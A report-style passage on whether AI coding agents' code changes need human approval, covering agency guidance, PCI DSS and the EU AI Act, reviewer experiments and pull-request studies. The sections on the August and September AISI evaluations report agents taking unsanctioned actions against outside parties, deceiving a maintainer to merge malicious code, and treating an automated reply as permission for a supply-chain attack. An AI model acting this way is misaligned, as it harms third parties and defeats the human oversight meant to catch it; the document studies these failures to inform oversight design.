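The most detailed official advice on agents is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. This non-binding guidance recommends that a person approve any high-impact action beforehand, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions are high-impact. It allows approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, but recommends both agreement among the agents and a person's approval when the stakes are high.

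That is closer to Monperrus's proposal than to a rule that people approve everything. But the six agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude most payment code. The two recommendations are compatible if the approval steps exist mainly to stop agents from moving beyond low-risk work, which the guidance gives as one purpose of human oversight. A company that lets agents edit its payment system has departed from the advice on low-risk use, regardless of who approved the edit.

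The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, recorded in a register, and no write access to the logs of its behaviour. In one of their examples, an agent that installs updates can write to almost any file on the company's devices. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies would have required a person to approve the log deletion first. They also recommend being able to return a system to a known good state, and ask organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

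NIST is further from giving instructions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation, and named deployment pipelines as a possible subject for a demonstration project. After receiving more than 600 responses, NIST set out ten design principles in October, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, every agent would have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. People would become involved as the stakes rise. NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards do not fully meet all ten principles.

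These principles are advice too. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes NIST's wider programme on agents as a route to voluntary guidelines, some of which it predicts will become standards in practice. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project to adapt the federal controls to AI, may carry more force. (The title follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.) NIST still lists the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposals. Until it finishes them, federal agencies must decide for themselves whether an agent can give the approval that CM-3 requires.

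NIST's guidance has similar gaps on what happens after a failure. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents and on what organisations should log. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten practices that are already available. These are voluntary and address companies that train and evaluate frontier models, so they give only indirect help to a company that just deploys an agent.

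OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* for 2026. It recommends human confirmation of high-impact or destructive actions, separate agent identities with limited permissions, and logs that reveal tampering. It also treats people's trust in agents as a separate risk, because an agent can persuade someone to approve a harmful action with a false explanation. A company that follows OWASP would therefore need to show approvers the actual change rather than rely on the agent's summary.

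### When Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and only once the high-risk rules begin to apply. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against over-trusting it, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

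An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs third-party assessment under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk if its intended use is on the Act's list, which includes hiring, assessing individuals' creditworthiness, border control and safety components of critical infrastructure.

Writing and releasing software is not on the list, so most deployment agents probably fall outside Article 14. A bank's system for scoring loan applicants is high-risk, but an agent that edits its code is a software-development tool, and the Act doesn't class the agent as high-risk merely because of what it edits. The bank still has to control changes to the scoring system. An agent could come within Article 14 if its provider intended it as a safety component in running a power grid, or if an employer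 used it to evaluate developers' performance.

Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 does not require sign-off on each action. Monitoring by a competent person who can stop the system might be enough. For remote biometric identification, the Act does require in most cases that two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The drafters chose not to extend this requirement to other high-risk systems.

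European payment firms face a more direct rule under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires financial firms to record, test, assess and approve changes to their systems. Its detailed rules require the functions that approve changes to be independent of those that request and carry them out. The rules refer to functions, not individuals, so it is unclear whether a separately managed reviewing agent would count as independent.

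### Two agents change a payment system

Suppose the online shop runs its own payment service, and customers complain that payments fail without explanation. An engineer asks an agent to record more detail about each failure. The agent's change copies the whole payment request, including the card number, into a log. A second agent, with its own account, reviews the change and approves it. The tests pass and the pipeline releases it. The shop has complete records of what both agents did and can reverse the change within minutes, but no person has read it.

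| Rule | Whom it binds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, review and approval (CM-3) | Federal systems and FedRAMP Classes C and D | Unclear: no explicit need for a human, but the organisation must have given the agent authority to approve |
| SP 800-53, impact analysis (CM-4) | Federal systems and FedRAMP Classes B to D | Met only if an agent analysed the security effects before release |
| SP 800-53, dual authorisation (CM-5(4)) | Organisations that select it | Broken: no individual approved the change |
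| PCI DSS, manual review (6.2.3.1) | Businesses that handle card data, by contract | Not triggered: nobody reviewed the code manually |
| PCI DSS, change approval (6.5.1) | The same businesses | Unclear: the agent may not be an authorised party |
| SLSA, two-party review | Voluntary | Broken, unless a valid robot exemption covers the change |
| Sarbanes-Oxley audit | Companies listed in the US, if the system affects their accounts | Unclear: depends on the control the company has defined and its evidence that the agent performs it reliably |
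| Digital Operational Resilience Act | EU financial firms | Unclear: depends on whether the reviewing agent is an independent function |
| Six-agency guidance | Advisory | Not followed, because nobody approved a high-stakes change |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems, once the rules apply | Outside its scope on these facts |

The change breaches PCI DSS, which forbids businesses to store full card numbers in readable form. Even approval by the company's most senior engineer would not have made it comply with the contract, but a reviewer who read the change might have stopped it.

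A written policy could settle some of the unclear results. The shop would have to name the person who authorised the second agent to approve changes, define which changes it may approve and keep evidence of how well it performs. It would also have to check who controls the two agents. If one engineer can edit the instructions of both, she can make the first write a change and the second accept it, so giving the agents separate accounts does not separate the duties. The six agencies describe the same problem with a procurement agent. An attacker who takes over one minor tool gains the agent's authority to approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate.

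Human sign-off would be a simpler remedy, but the stricter rules require two people. When an engineer reviews the change manually, PCI DSS requires a second person to approve it on management's behalf, and SLSA also requires two people in this case. The same pair can satisfy both if the organisation has authorised them to approve source code and both review the final version. They can also satisfy dual authorisation if they have the required expertise and carry out the release.

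Most of these rules would be formally satisfied even if both people approved the change without reading it. PCI DSS requires a little more of a business that designs its own alternative to the standard method of manual review. The business must meet the objective, as reproduced by WithPCI, that nobody can bypass the review and that it "is effective at discovering security vulnerabilities". Under this objective, unlike most of the other rules, an assessor could reasonably ask how many vulnerabilities the reviewers find.

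### Approval boards and failed changes

Two approvals for every payment change could take a long time, especially if one comes from a committee outside the team. The best-known evidence on this kind of delay comes from DORA, a software-delivery research programme at Google, unrelated to the EU law of the same initials. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) describes the programme's annual surveys from 2014 to 2017, which drew more than 23,000 responses. The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample was not random.

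Respondents chose one of four descriptions of their approval process: outside approval for every production change, outside approval for high-risk changes only, peer review, or no approval process. They also estimated how often their team released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly the team restored service after a failure and what share of changes failed. Teams that required outside approval tended to release less often, take longer to deliver changes and restore service more slowly. Outside approval was not correlated with the share of changes that failed. Teams that used peer review or had no approval process performed better overall.

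DORA's 2019 report, based on about 1,000 respondents, again found no evidence that formal approval from an outside board or senior manager was associated with fewer failures. Respondents whose changes needed such approval were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group.

Later editions have not reversed this. The 2023 report associated faster code reviews with 50 per cent higher delivery performance, which suggests that the speed of review matters as well as who does it. The 2024 report estimated that a 25 per cent rise in AI adoption went with a 7.2 per cent fall in software delivery stability. The 2025 report associated greater AI use with more output but still with less stability. The AI results do not show whether an outside board would have prevented the extra failures.

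The finding about boards is evidence against slow outside approval because it shows a drawback with no visible benefit. One plausible reason is that a board's members may know little about the code. Another is that a team that has to wait for a meeting tends to combine its changes into larger releases, which are harder to check. With agents, a board would have even less time to review each change. A team that produces 40 changes a day would bring 200 to a weekly board, and a two-hour meeting would allow 36 seconds for each.

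The surveys do not rule out that boards prevent some failures. Organisations with fragile systems may be more likely to set up a board, and if the board lowered their failure rate to the average, the survey would show no difference. Respondents also estimated their own results. The surveys count a change as a failure if it degrades service or needs an urgent fix, so the shop's card-number log would count as a success until somebody discovered it.

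The surveys compared outside approval with other arrangements, and teams that relied on peer review were among the better performers. A colleague who knows the payment code can read a change within hours and notice that it records card numbers, which a committee outside the team would probably miss. PCI DSS does not require a committee, and a release lead who works alongside the team can give management's approval.

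## Experiments on human reviewers, AI reviewers and unattended agents

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether reviewers notice a flaw very similar to the card-number log. They asked 150 volunteers, most of them software engineers, to review a 160-line change that let people register for a web service. The researchers had planted two flaws in it. When a database query failed, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old scrambling function that attackers can break quickly. Of the 33 volunteers who received no instruction about security, only one noticed the logging flaw, and that person worked at a bank that warns its staff about card numbers in logs.

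### How many planted flaws people find

The researchers told all the volunteers to take the review seriously and to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. They then randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups. One group got no further instruction. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two of these groups also got a checklist, one with 22 general questions and the other with seven questions specific to this change.

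| Instructions | Reviewers | Noticed the password in the log | Noticed MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, plus 22 general questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, plus seven tailored questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints the last figure as 61 per cent, but 28 of 41 is 68.)

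Reviewers found far more flaws when they were asked to look for security problems, and adding a checklist brought no measurable improvement. Braz and colleagues describe the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the detection rate rose a little over fourfold. Counting both flaws together, reviewers without the instruction made 8 of 66 possible detections (12 per cent), while those with the instruction but no checklist made 44 of 82 (54 per cent).

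The volunteers' explanations suggest that the instruction helped by directing their attention to security, but couldn't make up for gaps in their knowledge of cryptography. Those who missed the log without the instruction mostly said they had been thinking about something else, such as the structure of the code. One who missed MD5 expected "some separate security assessment" to deal with it. People who had been looking for security problems and still missed MD5 usually said they didn't know enough.

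People who spent longer on the review were also more likely to notice the log, although there was no clear link between review time and noticing MD5. The researchers didn't assign the review times, so careful people may both take longer and find more. Still, the result is a concern for a team that handles its agents' output by cutting each review from 40 minutes to 12.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), tested how much the type of flaw matters. Its 146 volunteers reviewed a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. For 80 of them, the change contained an SQL injection flaw, which can let text typed by a user become part of a database command. The other 66 saw a version that accepted negative numbers, which a user could exploit. Both flaws arise because the program doesn't properly check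 its input, but only SQL injection has a well-known pattern that reviewers can recognize.

Without any hint about security, 52 of the 80 found the SQL injection (65 per cent), while 14 of the 66 found the negative-number flaw (21 per cent, although the text of the paper gives 18). The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug in the same code to check effort, and 37 of the 66 people with the negative-number version found it (56 per cent), so laziness doesn't explain the gap.

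The login edit looks much more like the negative-number flaw than SQL injection. Nothing in its two lines matches a known pattern, so the reviewer has to ask who supplies the phone app's label and what would happen if it were false. On this evidence, the shop should not expect an ordinary reviewer to catch the flaw.

Next, the researchers warned people that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming the type or the line, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, compared with only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative-number flaw. Eight people mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. In all, 60 of the 146 participants never found the vulnerability in their code.

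### From volunteers to daily review

The worked example of escaped flaws assumed that rushed reviewers catch 10 per cent of the flaws that reach them and careful reviewers catch 40. The 2022 experiment produced 12 and 54 per cent, so those assumptions were not absurd. But the reviewers who caught 12 per cent were checking for quality as usual, without security in mind, rather than rushing. Giving reviewers more time without telling them what to look for may therefore help less than an organisation hopes.

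That formula also needs the human catch rate on flaws that automated checks have missed, which neither experiment measured. Conventional scanners look for MD5 and for database commands built from raw text, the flaws that people found most often. If a scanner removes those, reviewers are left with the harder ones. The catch rates for these were 3 and 21 per cent without a security instruction. With the instruction, the rate for the password log was 46 per cent. For the negative numbers, the total was 32 per cent once the warning had been given.

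The experiments differed from daily work in ways that push these rates both up and down. The volunteers did not know the code or the system around it, and their reward for finishing was a five-dollar donation to charity, so a team's own engineer might do better. But of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment, 357 gave up before the end, and those who stayed were probably more patient than a typical reviewer. The security instruction was also new to them and suggested that there was something to find. People would probably stop noticing it if it appeared on every pull request.

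Every volunteer reviewed flawed code, so the experiments can't show how often an alert reviewer objects to a sound change. The code was also the researchers' own, and agents' code may be harder to review well. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises work by Ji and colleagues, who report that developers over-trust generated code, skip critical review and rate it as more secure than human code despite evidence to the contrary. If that holds for professional reviewers, the human rates above are too high for changes made by an agent.

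### What an AI reviewer finds in its own code

*Broken by Default* (2026) includes a test of whether models miss vulnerabilities when they review their own code. The researchers used Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, to prove that 89 pieces of AI-written code were vulnerable. They gave each piece back to the model that had written it and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 of the 89 (78.7 per cent) as vulnerable.

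This result supports Monperrus's position more than that of his critics. Every item in the test was a mistake the reviewing model had just made, and it recognised nearly four out of five when asked to check the code. The paper treats the gap between writing and checking as a failing of the models, since they evidently had the knowledge but didn't apply it unprompted. The people in the 2022 experiment behaved similarly, missing flaws that many of them could have found if asked. Teams that use agents to review code should at least ask explicitly for a security review.

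The 78.7 per cent cannot be compared directly with the 54 per cent for instructed humans, because the code and the flaws were different. A solver can only prove what somebody can state mathematically, which favours self-contained errors. The login edit, by contrast, is dangerous because anyone can forge the label, which is a fact about the outside world. The sample is also small, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between roughly 69 and 86 per cent. The paper dates from April 2026, and developers have released stronger models since, so its figure is already out of date.

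The test also doesn't show whether a different model would have caught any of the 19 misses, because each model reviewed only its own work. Song's results suggested that a better second reviewer may matter more than a different one.

A larger gap is that all 89 pieces were vulnerable. A reviewer that condemned everything would have scored 100 per cent. To see why this matters, take the earlier team's 1,000 changes, 50 of them flawed, and a reviewing agent that catches 78.7 per cent of the flaws. It raises about 39 correct alarms. The share of its alarms that are real is

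correct alarms / (correct alarms + false alarms).

If the agent wrongly objects to 2 per cent of the 950 sound changes, it raises 19 false alarms, and about two-thirds of its alarms are real. At 10 per cent, it raises 95 false alarms, and 29 per cent of its alarms are real. At 30 per cent, it raises 285, and the share of real alarms falls to 12 per cent. These false-alarm rates are assumptions, but evidence that models over-criticise correct code makes the concern plausible.

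The false-alarm rate also affects the human workload. With 40 changes a day and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, people would have about five alarms a day to settle, which a team able to review 12 changes a day could manage. At 30 per cent they would have 13, and a backlog would form again.

All of this depends on how common flaws are. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites a study by Wessling in which 45 per cent of AI-written samples failed security tests. If ordinary changes were flawed that often, 87 per cent of the alarms would be real even with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate. Ordinary changes are probably flawed less often, since a small edit to a working product differs from a sample written for a test.

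Someone must also decide whether each alarm is right. In the 2021 experiment, most people who had missed the negative-number flaw still could not find it after learning that the code was vulnerable. An agent that only marks a change as risky may therefore help little. One that names the line and describes how an attacker would use it should help more, although the experiment did not test this kind of warning.

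Some published studies of AI review cannot provide a detection rate. For *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), researchers had three models write nine scripts, asked Claude Code to list up to five vulnerabilities in each, and recorded its findings unchanged. Nobody had established beforehand which flaws the scripts contained, so missed flaws could not be counted and a false alarm would have counted as a finding. The researchers chose this method because a non-expert who generates code with a model will probably review it with one too. That is a fair assumption, and they acknowledge that the method is no substitute for expert review.

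### The August report on unattended agents

Planted flaws stand in for accidental ones, but sign-off is also supposed to stop changes that somebody makes on purpose. The most striking evidence on this comes from a cybersecurity evaluation that went wrong at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in the evaluation had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI had deliberately given them access to the live internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

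AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent).

These figures are poor estimates of how often agents take such actions. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used material it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going outside the task. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed.

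It is not entirely clear what the agents were allowed to do. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems they could not. But AISI acknowledges that it never explicitly told them not to use their internet access to target outsiders, or not to deceive people, because this had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. Anyone who writes instructions for an unattended deployment agent is likely to leave out something equally obvious.

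In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used deception to try to get it approved. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but it writes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

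The maintainer's refusal was a success for human sign-off, because the agent could write the change and argue for it but could not merge it without someone else's consent. This single case doesn't show how many maintainers would have refused. This one was dealing with strangers, and Beck recalls that dealing with strangers led open-source projects to value review. A company's reviewer has much less reason for suspicion, because the change comes from an agent the company chose to run, perhaps under a colleague's name. An AI reviewer would not obviously have been safer than the maintainer, since the agent also tried to influence other automated coding tools.

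The incident also tested AISI's monitoring by accident. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving its systems, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But AISI had no monitoring on the evaluation itself, so staff learned of the behaviour days after it began. An organisation that lets agents release software without sign-off, and relies on stopping them if something looks wrong, should check whether it has measured both how long it takes to notice a problem and how long it then takes to stop the agents.

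### The September test

On 28 September, AISI published results from another purpose-built test, this time of GPT-6 Astra before its public release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) examines whether the model would tamper with software that other people will install when its task did not call for this. The test involved no live systems, and an automated auditor simulated the environment's responses. The researchers also used summaries of earlier work, like those agents normally receive when a long task outgrows the text they can process at once. This let them place the model in the middle of a long task without running all of it.

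GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then tightened the instructions to restrict the agents to the local systems it had listed, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

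In the finding most relevant to sign-off, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. On paper, the agent had sought authorisation for a high-stakes action and received an answer. A team has a similar approval process if its requests go to a default response or to a person who clicks yes out of habit.

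These percentages do not measure how often products that people can buy would behave this way. The researchers ran every test with cyber safeguards off, and they think those safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. They also put the models in situations resembling the July incident, where trouble was more likely than during an ordinary bug fix. The comparison between models is more informative than any single figure because all three faced the same kind of test.

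AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation. A model that detects signs of a simulation may misbehave more than it otherwise would because it treats the task as a game, or behave better because it thinks it is being tested. AISI judged it "possible" that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The July incident supports this modest claim, since a different developer's model had done so. The exact percentages are already dated, since the model AISI tested now has a successor, as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

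AISI's later study of the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), suggests that the problem extends beyond one company. In simulated challenges, most of the models tested took some unsanctioned actions, and Mythos 5 did so most often. The study counted influencing a human reviewer as a separate stage of the attack. When models held back, some of their stated reasons were that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, and others were practical obstacles.

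The researchers treat these explanations as only indicative, because many transcripts mixed several reasons and some were hard to interpret. But an agent's reason for stopping matters to anyone considering removing an approval step. An agent that stops because an action is out of bounds may stop whether or not anyone is checking, while one that stops because an attack looks impractical may think so partly because a reviewer could reject the change.

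## What pull requests and company records show about review of agents' code

Experiments with planted flaws measure what reviewers can do on an assigned task. Public projects on GitHub give a better view of reviewers' ordinary work, because they keep the history of every pull request, including its comments and whether anyone merged it. Most studies of agents' pull requests use the AIDev dataset, which Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*.

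### How AIDev identifies agents' work

The first version of the dataset contained 456,535 pull requests that five coding agents had opened by 22 June 2025. It has since grown to 932,791 requests in 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 requests from 2,807 repositories because it includes reviews and comments. Each of these repositories has at least 100 stars, which are bookmarks from GitHub users and a rough sign of popularity.

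Li and colleagues found the requests by searching for marks each product leaves. Devin opens requests from its own account. Codex, Copilot and Cursor work on branches whose names begin with the product's name, and Claude Code adds a line crediting Claude as co-author. If an agent leaves no such mark, the search misses its requests, and they can end up in the human comparison group. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) removed 1,044 requests from AIDev's human sample because bots or AI agents had written them.

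Human work can also be mistaken for an agent's, since anyone can give a branch a name that starts with "codex". Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, built a different dataset and did not accept a branch name as sufficient evidence. They excluded 38 per cent of their 4.56 million candidate pull requests, nearly all for that reason. Many of those were probably agents' work, so nobody knows exactly how many pull requests agents have opened.

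The smaller AIDev set is also uneven. Codex opened 21,799 of its pull requests (65 per cent), while Claude Code opened only 459. Half of the requests come from 22 repositories, and 8,913 come from one of these, mochilang/mochi. An average over the set therefore largely describes how a few projects used Codex. The requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and the companies behind these agents have since released several generations of stronger models.

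AIDev covers only public projects. A company can require approval in its private repositories and discipline people who ignore the rule, which a volunteer project can't do in the same way. Agents in companies may also work through employees' accounts. *Who Approved This?* (2026) studies a financial-technology startup where they do, and examines how this affects approval records used as compliance evidence.

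### Security work by agents

In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the smaller set to test whether people treat agents' security work differently from their other work. They searched titles and descriptions for words such as "password", "token" and "injection", then read the 2,598 matches by hand. They kept the 1,293 requests whose main purpose was to prevent, detect or repair a security weakness, which made up 3.85 per cent of all requests in the set. For comparison, they identified 634 security-related requests that people had written in some of the same repositories.

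| Author and type of request | Share merged | Median time to close |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, security-related | 61.5% | 3.92 hours |
| Agents, other | 77.3% | 0.11 hours |
| People, security-related | 79.2% | 7.00 hours |
| People, other | 83.5% | 4.41 hours |

The merge rates cover only requests that somebody had merged or rejected. Agents' security-related requests stayed open much longer than the median of 0.11 hours (under seven minutes) and drew more comments, an average of 2.5 against 1.0. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers examine agents' changes more closely when security is involved. They also calculate that the drop in merge rate for security work is 3.7 times as large for agents (15.8 percentage points) as for people (4.3 points).

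That last comparison is misleading, because the agents differ so much from one another.

| Agent | Merged, security-related | Merged, other | Median hours, security-related | Median hours, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 86.6% | 85.8% | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 74.5% | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 73.6% | 5.13 | 1.71 |
| Devin | 52.1% | 55.8% | 23.76 | 7.68 |
| Copilot | 49.6% | 55.5% | 18.32 | 12.87 |

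Codex has the highest merge rate, but it wrote only about 22 per cent of the security-related requests, compared with about two-thirds of the others. Copilot and Devin wrote most of the remaining security-related requests, and people merged only about half of these two agents' requests. If each security-related request had merged at its agent's rate for other work, the merge rate for security-related requests would have been roughly 65 per cent. On this rough calculation, the mix of agents accounts for about 12 points of the 15.8-point drop. The remaining drop of about 4 points is close to the drop for requests written by people.

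Siddiq and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They grouped pull requests by description length, which they used as a proxy for size. Among requests with short or medium descriptions, they found no significant difference in merge rates between security-related requests and others. Among those with long descriptions, 53.4 per cent of security-related requests merged, compared with 60.2 per cent of others. Description length partly reflects which agent wrote the request, since the median for security-related requests was 42 words for Codex and 421 for Claude Code.

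The finding that security-related requests take longer to close than other requests is better supported, because it holds for every agent. The difference was 16 hours for Devin but only about three minutes for Codex. Half of Codex's security-related requests closed within roughly four minutes of opening, which leaves little time for a second person to find a request, understand it and look for weaknesses.

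Even the longer waits apply only to requests whose stated purpose was security. The login edit was meant to let honest customers in, so under Siddiq and colleagues' definition it would probably count as ordinary work, the group with a median wait under seven minutes. They report that agents often add or extend login mechanisms as part of a larger feature without describing the change as security work. If reviewers give extra care to changes labelled as security, these changes will tend not to receive it.

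### Reverts, security smells and merge times

The record after merging looks more favourable to agents. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) added 4,027 human pull requests to the same 33,596 from agents and checked whether the merged changes were reverted, meaning undone by a later change, within 90 days. The revert rate was 11.5 per cent for people's changes, 6.1 per cent for Codex's and 14.5 per cent for Devin's. The rates for the other three agents were between 10.5 and 12.5 per cent, too close to the human rate to distinguish from it.

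Kraishan also searched the added code for security smells, which are patterns that often accompany a weakness. Typical examples are a password written directly into the code and a database command assembled from raw text. He found at least one in 2.9 per cent of agents' requests and 4.6 per cent of people's, an odds ratio of 0.63. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the ratio is approximately

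(0.029 / 0.971) / (0.046 / 0.954) = 0.62,

with the small discrepancy due to rounding. Claude Code was the exception among the agents, with smells in 9.5 per cent of its requests. Its requests were also about eight times as long as the others, which gives a smell more lines to appear in.

This test covered only the 8,933 pull requests with code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. It included pull requests that nobody merged, so the result describes the code that agents and people proposed and can't show how many smells got past review.

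*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, all in Python projects and with data up to November 2025. Agents' requests merged faster on average for all five products, but the difference was both statistically significant and more than negligible only for Copilot and Codex, and it was small for both. For Codex, the effect size (Cliff's delta) was −0.21. If no merge times were tied, this would mean that a randomly chosen Codex request merged faster than a randomly chosen human one about 60 per cent of the time.

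Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also traced bugs to the changes that introduced them. Agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce a bug, or less likely, though most of the differences were not significant.

These results seem to conflict with the long waits for agents' security work, but the studies timed different things.

| Study | Requests | What it timed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
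| Siddiq and colleagues | All closed requests from agents | Opening to merge or rejection | Security-related requests took longer |
| Kraishan | Agents' requests with a recorded review | Opening to first human review | Claude Code waited longest, with a median of 12.6 hours; the others waited 1 to 4 |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Merged Python requests from agents and people | Opening to merge | Agents' requests merged faster on average |

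Counting only merged pull requests leaves out those that people argued over for weeks and then rejected. It omits a larger share of agents' work, because people reject that work more often. After adjusting for differences between repositories, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues estimate that a request had a 43 per cent chance of merging if it came from Devin and 84 per cent if it came from Claude Code. The rate for people in those projects was about 85 per cent. Devin's merged requests are therefore not representative of all its work.

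Kraishan's waiting times also leave out requests that nobody formally reviewed, because these have no time to first review. Only 5.4 per cent of Codex's requests had review records, compared with 51.2 per cent of Copilot's. A product can therefore have a reported wait of an hour or more even if its users merge nearly all its requests immediately.

None of these studies assigned tasks at random. Developers may give agents small, clear jobs and keep the awkward ones, which would make agents' changes faster to merge and less likely to need reverting. The comparison between products has the same weakness. Codex's revert rate was half the human rate, but this may partly reflect the tasks people gave it.

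A short wait can also mean that reviewers have come to trust an agent. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe two pull requests from Devin to a project called instructor. On the first, a maintainer asked for several revisions and had to tell the agent twice to leave a file alone. Much later, the same maintainer merged another of Devin's requests with hardly any discussion, after it had passed 13 of 15 automated checks. The merge time alone doesn't show whether the agent had improved or the maintainer had stopped looking as closely.

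### Who reviews agents' requests

Duma and colleagues report that 61.4 per cent of the 33,596 requests from AIDev had no recorded review. This figure needs to be compared with the one for people's requests in the same repositories. The shares below, calculated from their counts, make that comparison.

| | Agents' requests, all repositories | Agents' requests, shared repositories | People's requests, shared repositories |
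|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Review by AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Review by people only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Review by both | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |

In repositories with both kinds of request, agents' work was slightly more likely than people's to get a review. At least one person took part in reviewing 30.1 per cent of the agents' requests and 30.8 per cent of the people's. The main difference was how often an AI reviewer also took part. These figures give weak support to the idea that projects accept agents' code in particular with little scrutiny, and rather stronger support to the idea that many projects accept all code that way.

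The overall unreviewed share of 61.4 per cent depends heavily on the remaining repositories, where about three-quarters of agents' requests had no review. One project, mochilang/mochi, could account for much of this. If none of its 8,913 requests was reviewed, they would make up 43 per cent of all unreviewed requests, and excluding them would lower the overall share from 61 to 47 per cent.

Human reviews of agents' and people's requests also differ in content. Duma and colleagues used text rules to sort people's comments. In the shared repositories, 26 per cent of the comments that people left on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with under 2 per cent on people's requests. A person may give such an instruction after reading the code carefully, or only because a warning appeared. Comments that fit no other category were counted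 as "human review", including "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so that category contains many comments with no evaluation.

Some evidence suggests that AI-written code takes people more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect closer scrutiny or code that needed more correction.

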